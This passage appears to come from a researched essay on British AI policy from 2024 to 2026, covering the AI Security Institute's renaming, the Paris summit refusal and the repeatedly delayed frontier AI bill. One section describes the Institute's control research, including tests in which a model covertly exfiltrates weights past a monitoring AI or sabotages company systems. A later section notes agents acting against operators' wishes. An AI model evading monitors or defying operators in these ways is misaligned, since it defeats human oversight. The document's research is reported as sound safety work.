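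Three months after its warning about science fiction, the committee did not press the matter, and its main public dispute with ministers was about other issues. In a letter on 2 May, Stowell (2024) told Donelan she was pleased that the government agreed with the committee's assessment of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach". UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* called in its headline for more action on copyright and competition, and Stowell described the work on copyright as "inadequate and deteriorating".

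### The judgements that events have overtaken

By November 2024 the new Labour government had asked Clifford, who had made the case for urgency at Bletchley, to write a plan for exploiting AI's opportunities. The committee had wanted this kind of rebalancing, but the government had its own reasons for seeking growth. Hansard's record of that month's Lords debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), quotes Stowell as saying that the committee's overall assessment "looks sound". She did not repeat the phrase about science fiction. She asked again for warning signs of biological attacks and destructive cyber weapons, and said these signs mattered more as developers built AI that could direct itself.

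Patrick Vallance, the Labour minister who replied, told peers that experts hotly debated the existential threat. According to Hansard, he quoted LeCun, who thought it "preposterously ridiculous", and then Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it was time to confront the threat. He said a government team would consider in the long term whether "autonomous harm" might emerge. Sunak's officials had taken almost exactly the same position before Bletchley. Vallance promised binding requirements for a handful of developers, but in the same speech he called voluntary testing "the correct" model.

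The committee's forecast about catastrophe has held up so far. As of December 2026, two months before its three-year period ends, AI is not known to have caused deaths on the scale the committee described. But the committee's account of what the models could do is now out of date. In 2023 a cyber-security expert told members that language models gave hackers greater efficiency rather than "game-changing capability leaps". The leading models can now find serious flaws in widely used software. They can also complete projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so the inability to plan that Russell described is less of an obstacle than it was. The ten-year forecast may still prove correct, but one of the main reasons for it has weakened.

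Concern about existential risk did not decline as the members had hoped. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included AI systems that might evade human control in his annual account of threats to the country, though he said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library. Some members of the committee also returned to the subject. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that Dido Harding, who had helped to write the 2024 report, asked for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Her model was Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology, which the government had set up in 1982, before much of the science was possible. *Superintelligent AI* also reports that another peer praised the idea later that week while arguing for an international agreement on superintelligence like those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

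## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Over the next year it did more research on loss of control than before, though people who had called Sunak's agenda science fiction might have seen the new name as a victory. The main subject it dropped was bias, which many of these critics had wanted the government to take more seriously.

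### The refusal in Paris

Three days before Kyle's announcement, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the French successor to the Bletchley meeting. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that 60 countries signed, including France, China and India, committing to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI.

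JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the delegates that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and better answers to "harder questions" about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint anything in the text that ministers disagreed with. When a peer asked in July about the refusal to sign, Twycross (2025), replying for the government, repeated the explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

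Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US", a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Keir Starmer's spokesperson said officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position", The Guardian reported. This claim is hard to accept entirely because journalists were already reporting American objections to the wording.

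An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP saw a real risk that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would stop giving the Institute access to their latest models. The fear was reasonable because the companies provided that access voluntarily. The MP did not claim to know why ministers had refused to sign.

The refusal to sign the Paris declaration does not look like a concession to critics of the Bletchley summit. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas welcomed the declaration as a shift away from talk of existential threats towards human rights, inclusion and the future of work. The unions and campaigners behind the open letter of October 2023 had asked for attention to much the same subjects. Ministers could have pleased these critics by signing,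 but instead complained that the text contained too little about national security.

### What Kyle announced in Munich

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He then spent much of the speech on dangers. He said that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code, and that criminals had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call. "These aren't distant possibilities", he added.

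Along with the new name, Kyle announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month ministers had set out plans to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for producing such images. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. Kyle told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights. Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public.

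The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, which its new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated separately from the Institute. Neither side mentioned money. The government said the two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and that it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government would also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which infers how people use AI from anonymised conversations with Claude, to adapt its policies on workers and innovation.

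On 24 February, Kyle told MPs in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". The same day he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute" (Kyle, 2025). He cited no evidence of what the public expected. In both documents he tied security to prosperity, arguing that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without dealing with its risks.

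### The wording on bias and free speech

Kyle said in the press release that the Institute's work "won't change". Officials wrote in the same release that the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Readers could reasonably wonder whether the second statement described a change or existing practice.

Kyle's later wording did not settle the matter. In Munich he used the present tense, saying the Institute's scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In the written statement he said their work "doesn't centre on" such questions and that they had "always" had the same priorities. In the letter to Onwurah he returned to the future tense, saying the Institute "will not focus on" bias.

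The Institute had studied bias, most visibly in its experiment on careers advice. The UK government's founding paper for the Institute had listed "systemic discrimination" among the subjects for early tests. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its research on societal impacts. Research on societal impacts may never have been central to the Institute's programme, but ministers had promised it. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Sunak had wanted the Institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

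Kyle also ruled out freedom of speech, but nobody had assigned that subject to the Institute. It was not among the Institute's four areas for testing, and the nearest subjects were disinformation and the effects of AI on democracy.

His letter to Onwurah said the government would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, its existing competition to reduce bias in AI, and through the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that a system is trustworthy. Neither was a new programme to replace the old one, and neither, as he described them, would test new frontier models for bias.

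### The Institute's research before and after

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. In it, staff warned that they could not disclose all their methods and aims because some of the work was sensitive. The agenda can still be compared with the founding paper.

| Area | Plans in November 2023 | Plans in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
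| Misuse | Cyber-crime, biology and chemistry, acquiring weapons, large-scale disinformation | Cyber-attacks, harmful uses of science, and a separate programme on crime |
| Societal harms | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological effects, democracy | Manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, overreliance, jobs, failures in vital services; no programme on bias or discrimination |
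| Safeguards | Whether attackers can get round a model's protections or steal its weights | The same kind of testing, with more research on how to improve the protections |
| Loss of control | Whether models can deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human intervention | The same abilities, plus whether models are inclined to use them and how to prevent it |

The agenda still covered societal harms. It included a new programme for 2025 on "societal resilience", which covered changes in the labour market and the danger of building unreliable AI into essential services. Another programme examined whether chatbots could manipulate people. The researchers also planned to study careers advice again, this time to find out whether taking advice from AI was good or bad for people's wellbeing. They did not mention the question about social class that had interested delegates at Bletchley.

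The AI Security Institute continued to study AI's effects on society after the renaming. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, a December study of how they persuade people, and a February 2026 pilot study of how much AI helped workers with common tasks. In April 2025, the Institute also announced 20 grants for research on AI's wider effects, under a scheme it had opened before the renaming. Meyer had written on the day of Kyle's announcement that the Institute was no longer watching societal risks, which was a fair inference from the press release but proved too broad.

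### Research on loss of control grew

Meyer also thought the Institute no longer seemed concerned with AI escaping human control. The press release encouraged this reading, because officials mentioned weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse images but did not explicitly mention loss of control. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for stronger AI safety policy, made the same inference in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring whether the aeroplane was safe.

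Kyle contradicted the inference in his speech the same day. He said the Institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He used milder language in the written statement and the letter to Onwurah, but still warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as the people using them.

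On 11 March, less than four weeks after the renaming, the AI Security Institute said it was hiring for two teams working to counter loss of control. One worked on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. The other worked on control, or preventing a system from doing serious harm even if alignment has failed, for example by restricting its access to computers or having another model monitor it. In an advertisement for the control team that spring, the Institute told applicants they would join a group of 11 researchers and added, "The risks from AI are not sci-fi, they are urgent."

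In the May agenda, the Institute described 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting it. The control team was building imitations of the software and computer systems that AI companies use, to check whether a model could sabotage them. It was also studying how companies might apply security methods designed for untrustworthy people to untrustworthy AI.

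The alignment team was concerned with more distant dangers. It wanted to find ways to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". As part of this work, the researchers hoped to prove mathematically that if a training process had run to completion, the resulting system would have a certain property, such as honesty. They would then use experiments to judge whether real training came close enough to completion for the proof to apply. This research would not help the police investigate fraud, and it was closer to the subject Kuszynski had wanted to leave to philosophers than anything on the Bletchley programme was.

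In the summer of 2025, the Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) described a fund of more than £15 million, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million for researchers in any country. By February 2026 the Institute had announced 60 funded projects, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million. Several funders contributed, so the British government's own spending was less than the total. Still, its role in organising the fund suggests that it did not consider loss of control a fantasy.

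The growth began before the Institute was renamed. In August 2024, staff announced that they would study how a developer might show that a future system was safe from loss of control. Publications and grants give an incomplete picture of the Institute's priorities, because they leave out secret work and do not show how it divided its staff and budget. Still, everything it published indicates that the Institute continued to test for loss of control after February 2025 and put much more effort into preventing it.

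### What the critics gained and lost

The government adopted the language, but not the policy, wanted by critics who thought the dangers were imaginary. Kyle emphasised cyber-attacks and child abuse images, as Tina Stowell had urged ministers to do a year earlier. Clegg had wanted more said about the benefits of AI, and Kyle promised jobs, lower taxes and faster growth. But the government was now funding research on superintelligence, which these critics had considered a waste of effort.

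The change was worse for organisations concerned about present harms. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes at length a statement by Birtwistle, who welcomed action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the Institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether they still had a plan to deal with it. He told The Independent that inaction could turn the public against AI, and cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

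Kyle later answered Birtwistle's question about a plan in his letter, but only by pointing to existing programmes. The Institute's new interest in the labour market might produce useful evidence for trade unions, but it would not give workers a say over the software their employers used, which the unions had asked for in 2023.

The AI Now Institute had also signed the open letter, but the statement by its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), did not mention bias. She worried that armed forces and intelligence agencies were adopting frontier models that hackers could attack and that could leak sensitive training data to an enemy. She welcomed signs that the renamed institute might examine these dangers. But she feared that superficial checks would give unsafe systems a "clean chit", and wanted an evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

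The agreement with Anthropic shows why Khlaaf was concerned about independence. On the day Kyle promised more rigorous testing of frontier models, his department announced that it would explore using a leading developer's products in public services. A poor test result would now embarrass a partner of the same department, although the negotiating unit was separate from the Institute and a government can buy a company's product and still test it honestly. The agreement gives the capture claim a more concrete basis than it had at Bletchley, but it does not show that Anthropic influenced any test.

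Some advocates of faster AI adoption were also unimpressed. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the new name achieved little and that she would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that taught organisations how to use AI. The Center for AI Policy, which had feared that the Institute would ignore faults in the models themselves, had more reason to be satisfied once the Institute published its research agenda.

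### Why the government changed the name

The official documents give two reasons for the renaming: that "security" described the Institute's work better, and that security would help the economy grow. Two other explanations, that ministers were conceding the science-fiction charge or that they were signalling to the Trump administration, are inferences. Kyle gave neither explanation, and Axios's report included no motive from the anonymous sources who gave it the new name a day early.

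Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, supported the first official reason, saying that the Institute's focus "from the start has been on security". He and Kyle both had an interest in presenting the change as continuity, so Bhatti's agreement is more persuasive. She opposed the new name but thought the Institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks. However, the government had written in the founding paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope". In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, still listed impacts on society among the Institute's subjects for testing.

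The new name also fits some of the later research poorly. As the Center for AI Policy pointed out, English speakers usually talk of safety when a machine may be faulty and of security when somebody may attack. "Security" suits control research reasonably well, because that research treats the AI system as a possible attacker. Alignment research aims to build a system that would not try to attack, so "safety" describes it better. If the old name was inaccurate, it had been just as inaccurate throughout 2024, so its inaccuracy does not explain the timing of the change.

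The government's pursuit of growth helps to explain why Kyle announced the Anthropic agreement at the same time as the new name, but not why he chose the word "security" or excluded bias. He had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan only weeks earlier, and he assured the Munich audience that testing was neither "a barrier to market access" nor an obstacle to innovation. But Kyle also argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, and a company that buys hiring software has good reason to care whether it discriminates.

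The evidence that the renaming was a concession to the science-fiction charge is weaker. Staff at the Institute knew of the label. In November 2024, three months before the renaming, its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote that "AI safety isn't sci-fi" and that people who worried about these risks should measure them. Kyle's remark about doomsayers also suggests he wanted to distance himself from the tone of 2023. The crimes he emphasised were similar to those on Stowell's list. But child abuse images and fraud were growing problems that any government might have chosen to emphasise, and Labour had other reasons for avoiding Sunak's style.

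Labour's later decisions are stronger evidence against this explanation. It kept the research on loss of control, which a government giving in to people who thought the risk was imaginary would have cut. It also dropped the work on bias, though giving in to complaints about neglected harms would have meant keeping it. At most, ministers may have chosen a more sober name to protect the research from ridicule, which would be a response to the criticism without giving in to it, but no official gave this as the reason.

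Many observers attributed the renaming to Britain's alignment with the United States. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) said Britain was reshaping its policy to align better with the United States, and Meyer saw a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the Paris refusal the first indication of the change. Nine months later, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) also linked the British shift to Washington's new priorities. These writers mostly drew on the same speeches and dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

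Vance spoke on 11 February and Kyle made his announcement three days later. That was hardly enough time to set up a team with the Home Office, arrange work with a defence laboratory and negotiate with Anthropic, so Kyle had probably planned most of the announcement before Vance's speech. But he could already tell what the new administration thought, because Trump had won the election in November 2024 and had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safeguards in January.

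The best evidence that Kyle was addressing an American audience is his denial that the Institute dealt with free speech. Critics of Bletchley had hardly mentioned censorship, but Vance had told the Paris summit that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and the Trump administration was hostile to programmes on diversity and inclusion. An assurance about bias and free speech answered both concerns. This remains an inference, because free speech online was also contentious in Britain and Kyle may have had British voters in mind as well.

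A signal of this kind would also fit the Institute's later research. The Labour MP who spoke to The Guardian had said that Britain could lose access to American companies' newest models. A minister who feared that could change the name, drop the subject most likely to annoy Washington and keep the tests for weapons and loss of control. In Munich, Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously, which would have helped. This explanation accounts for the timing and the odd choice of exclusions better than the other three, though the government's wish for growth probably contributed too.

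Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did, so it was not copying an American name. If Kyle was trying to please the Trump administration, he had to guess what it wanted. A bill in Congress had proposed a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability the year before, but the United States still had an AI Safety Institute when Kyle spoke. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was planning a new name that kept "safety". The administration eventually settled on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

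## The frontier AI bill from July 2024 to May 2026

Labour won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models by law. By May 2026 it had not introduced a bill or published the consultation it had promised to hold first. People who had called Rishi Sunak's agenda science fiction could see this, like the Institute's new name, as a sign that ministers had come to agree with them.

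### What ministers wanted the law to do

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In February 2024, while still in opposition, Peter Kyle had described the idea as a statutory code that would require AI companies to share information about their testing.

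As technology secretary, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that November that the voluntary agreements on testing worked but that leading developers needed a legally binding element, Tech Monitor reported. According to the trade magazine Computing, he also assured technology firms that he would not let the law become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which everybody adds a favourite measure. His bill would only give legal force to the voluntary agreements and make the Institute an arm's-length body, separate from his department.

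In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), Kyle told MPs that he wanted the second change to keep the Institute out of "the rough and tumble of politics" and beyond the reach of any minister, including himself. On the first change, he said that nobody who understood the power of the coming models "could go on TV and justify" leaving them to a voluntary code. But he stressed to any companies listening that he was "not changing the voluntary code itself".

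Press reports made the law sound stricter. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* described it as a requirement to submit large language models to the Institute for testing. That would have been a real change from the loosely worded agreement at Bletchley. To make testing mandatory, ministers would have had to decide which models to cover, how early companies must submit them, and what would happen if a company refused or a model failed. They intended to settle such questions through the consultation.

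People who alleged regulatory capture had reason to be suspicious of a law that copied commitments the companies had already accepted, but the law would still have removed the companies' freedom to abandon them.

Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords in November 2024 that the law would focus on "those systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", according to Hansard. Existing regulators would continue to regulate uses of AI in their own fields. Labour was therefore planning to legislate on future systems, the subject that critics of the Bletchley summit considered most speculative.

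### The first postponement

On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that his ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements" on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Euronews, 2024). The government did not list a bill that day, though many observers had expected one, and Bird & Bird found nothing in the official briefing notes about what the law would contain.

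Observers then expected a draft by the end of the year, but none appeared. In January 2025 the government agreed with the Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). SCL reported this on 17 January, three days before Donald Trump returned to office.

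Ministers were vaguer after that. On 10 February, Vallance told peers that frontier models were "the unregulated area" and that the government would legislate on them "in due course" (Hansard (2025)). The next day the Labour MP Jon Pearce asked him whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the bill. Vallance replied that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what it might look like (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister* (2025)). His answer avoided the question, since the repeal could have affected those discussions too.

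Two weeks later, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest because they feared a backlash from the new American administration. Its sources disagreed about how far the work had gone. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The first account fits what Vallance had told MPs, but both could be true if officials had a draft that ministers had not approved.

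Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, worried that ministers were delaying the bill to please Trump, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. By early March, the law firm Lewis Silkin was telling clients in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) to expect the bill in the summer "if at all".

### A wider bill and a missing consultation

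On 29 April 2025, Vallance promised peers a consultation "later this year" (Hansard, 2025). In June, The Guardian reported a second, longer delay, this time quoting Kyle, who now planned a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety for the next session of Parliament. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* put the delay at a year or more, and Lewis Silkin expected the new session to begin in May 2026 (*AI regulation update*, 2025).

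The copyright dispute was over ministers' proposal to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work, which newspapers and the creative industries were campaigning against. Vallance had told MPs in February that nobody disputed the law on reproducing a book, and that the argument was about software that collects hundreds of thousands of books from the web to learn how to write one.

Peers fought over the same issue while considering a separate bill on the use of data, which the two Houses sent back and forth until it became law on 19 June 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that the final Act contained very little on AI and copyright, but gave the government nine months to report on some of the options. Ministers had also promised further talks. Kyle's two-part bill thus gained a third subject, on which there was much less agreement than on testing.

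The consultation did not appear that summer. When a peer asked for its date, Vallance replied on 2 July that the government was "looking at the case for legislation" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government had already accepted that case in January. On 21 July he was more positive, saying that officials were preparing a consultation but that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Hansard, 2025).

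Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. On 17 November Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the department, told peers that she could not confirm when a bill would come and that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before the copyright talks had finished (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The parliamentary group on AI and copyright was due to hold its first meeting the next day, five months after the data bill became law.

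Ministers announced 37 bills in the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and none was an AI bill. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called the subject "conspicuous in its absence". The Regulating for Growth Bill would, however, create "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) also listed a police bill with a legal framework for facial recognition, one of the technologies that had worried the signatories of the 2023 open letter.

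### The complaints and the case for waiting

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, was the most persistent critic of the delay. Peers had debated his private member's bill for an AI regulator in March 2024, and he questioned ministers about legislation in April, July and November 2025. In July he gave the example of people whose job applications are rejected by software. They may not know that AI was involved, and no regulator is responsible for recruitment. In November he said that Labour, like the Conservatives before it, had adopted a policy of "wait and see". He cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 72% of respondents said they would feel more comfortable with AI if there were specific laws on it.

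In spring 2026 Holmes argued in Computer Weekly that ministers had themselves indicated a need for new law on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and sandboxes. On 4 June, three weeks after the King's Speech, he told peers that he was not sure "wait and see is ever an optimal approach" (Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*).

But Holmes wanted a law covering the whole economy, which Labour had never promised. Kyle's bill would not have helped a rejected job applicant. If the frontier bill had been displacing a law on present harms, postponing it should have made room for one, but ministers did not take up Holmes's proposal either. They preferred narrower measures, such as making developers criminally liable for models that can produce child sexual abuse material. This suggests their reluctance to pass a general AI law had little to do with the frontier-risk agenda.

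Other peers focused on safety. In July 2025, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted Kyle's Munich speech to Vallance, including the statement that the dangers "aren't distant possibilities". He asked why, if that was so, the government was not acting more urgently. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent and pointed to other legislation, including the Online Safety Act.

Viscount Colville, an independent peer, complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March 2025 without a safety card, a document explaining how a developer has tested a model. He overstated the companies' commitment at Bletchley when he said they had agreed not to do this. But the example shows the weakness of a voluntary system, because the government could not penalise Google. Vallance replied by describing the Institute's work and did not say whether testing should become compulsory.

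There was a reasonable case for waiting. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that supported legislation, warned in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that experts disagreed about which risks were most urgent, what future systems would be able to do and how best to test them. A law that specified the wrong tests could have locked developers and officials into using them. Vallance told MPs that "if you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them", but that a government that misses a danger also has a problem. The voluntary system was also producing results. According to Lloyd, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by November 2025.

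In the same exchange, Lord Ranger, a Conservative who advised small AI companies, said that the European Union's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies there and could cost a business up to €500,000 a year. Lloyd called this "an extremely good point". It was a poor argument against Kyle's bill, because a law on a handful of very large developers would have cost small companies nothing. Ranger's figures applied better to the kind of law that Holmes wanted.

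The case for waiting also depended on the Institute being effective without legal powers. It could only advise a developer to fix a fault. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, which regulators could block a system if they found serious risks in its design. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the main example he could think of was the legal conditions on automated decisions. He said that most regulators check compliance after release, and he thought that this, combined with the Institute's testing before release, was "an appropriate starting position".

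### Whether ministers used the science-fiction charge

Ministers answered many questions about the bill, but none cited the science-fiction charge as a reason for its delay. Kyle and Vallance did not mention it when the Commons committee asked about the bill, and neither did Vallance or Lloyd in the Lords exchanges of April, July and November 2025. In April, Vallance said the consultation would cover artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence, as it arrives", which suggests that he did not think such machines were fantasies.

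In January 2026 the government told the Lords that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Westminster Brief). This was a cautious version of the claim that superintelligence is implausible. However, Labour had planned its law for the next generation of models, whether or not anyone ever built a superintelligence.

Narayan went further in his evidence the following month. He had just returned from an AI summit in India, and contrasted its 250,000 participants with the 250 or so at Bletchley, who he said had held "a very insular, elite conversation" about "super long-term risk" and the opportunities of AI. He was pleased that governments now talked more about harms people were already experiencing, such as violence against women and girls. Much of this was similar to the views of the organisers of the 2023 open letter.

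Narayan was describing a change in international discussions, though, not explaining why there was no bill. He also called Bletchley "a remarkable moment of UK leadership" and spoke proudly of the Institute's fund for alignment research. His remarks show that at least one minister had accepted part of the criticism by early 2026, but they came a year after the first postponement and are weak evidence about its cause. He also told the committee that governments regulate better when they can name a particular harm, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI. Someone with those views would not rush to pass a general law on frontier models.

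The order of events also makes it less likely that the science fiction charge changed ministers' minds. Critics had been making it since autumn 2023, and Tina Stowell warned about "sci-fi" scenarios in February 2024, the same month Kyle described his statutory code. Labour still went on to promise legislation in its manifesto, so if the charge did change ministers' minds, it did so long after they had first heard it.

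Few of the critics got what they wanted, either. The outcome suited Sarah Kuszynski, who had feared heavy regulation, but Stowell's committee and the campaigners who attended Bletchley had wanted binding rules.

Without a bill, the largest developers kept their freedom to withdraw from testing. In November 2025 Clement-Jones asked whether the lack of a bill after the copyright talks would show "the influence of big tech" on the government. This accusation differs from the capture claim of 2023, because talk of catastrophe had led to the promise of a binding law, and the companies were better off when ministers failed to pass it.

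### Washington, growth and copyright

American policy is the best-supported explanation for the first postponement. People inside the Labour Party gave this explanation to The Guardian, and ministers' wording changed from "shortly" in January 2025 to "in due course" three weeks into Trump's presidency. But the sources were anonymous, and other outlets mostly repeated The Guardian's report. The bill was also late before Trump took office, although he had won the election by then. In November 2024 Vallance had described Labour's approach as closer to the American one than to the European one, a comparison that became awkward when Trump abandoned Biden's policy.

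The government's desire for growth is hard to separate from its relations with Washington, because much of the investment it wanted was American. City AM reported that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American technology firms. Investors had promised £24.3 billion for AI-related projects at a summit in October 2024. Vallance told peers in April 2025 that any new law had to "incentivise investment and innovation". Kendall called growth her "absolute first priority" in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, treats growing the economy and reducing risk as competing objectives for the British government.

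Ministers came to think that growth required them to wait, but in November 2024 Vallance had cited the same investment summit as a reason to legislate, because business leaders there had said that companies needed more certainty. The government's view of what investors wanted changed over the next three months, and Trump's return is the most obvious explanation.

Copyright explains the second postponement better, and ministers openly gave it as a reason. If Kyle had introduced his narrow bill in the summer of 2025, peers would probably have tried to attach copyright amendments to it, as they had with the data bill. He therefore had a practical reason to deal with both subjects together, though no minister publicly cited the risk of amendments. But copyright does not explain the delay in February, when the plan was still for a narrow bill. It also only partly explains the bill's omission in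 May 2026, because Parliament's nine-month deadline for the copyright report had passed in March.

There is less evidence that ministers feared losing access to new models. Vallance told MPs in February 2025 that it was important that the big companies "want to work with" the Institute, and he had earlier defended voluntary testing on the same grounds. A company that resented a legal duty might release its models late in Britain, or show the Institute only what the law required. But the Labour MP who worried about access that month was talking about the Paris declaration, and none of the reported insiders linked the fear to the bill. Kyle's promise to leave the code unchanged would also have made a hostile reaction from companies less likely.

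Pressure on parliamentary time probably played a small part. Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, in *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), that within days of taking office he had asked for an extra bill on cyber security, after a classified briefing on the country's weaknesses. His department was also responsible for the data bill, to which peers had tabled 230 amendments by December 2024. A third bill would have been hard to get through that winter. But the session lasted 22 months, and in May 2026 the government found room for 37 new bills. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) describes Starmer as by then facing "his sternest political test yet". That may have made a dispute with technology companies or the creative industries less appealing. A shortage of parliamentary time cannot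 explain the missing consultation, because the government could have published one without using any.

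## What testing and incidents since 2023 show about the charge

While ministers put off the frontier AI bill, the Institute kept testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. By December 2026 it had three years of results, and AI agents had acted against their operators' wishes in several incidents that summer. In 2023 critics and ministers had argued mostly about forecasts. There is now evidence on whether the dangers were implausible, and enough of a record on spending and law to judge whether attention to them displaced work on present harms.

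### The Institute's hacking tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. A success rate is little use once models pass nearly every task, so researchers also measure the length of the tasks that models can complete.

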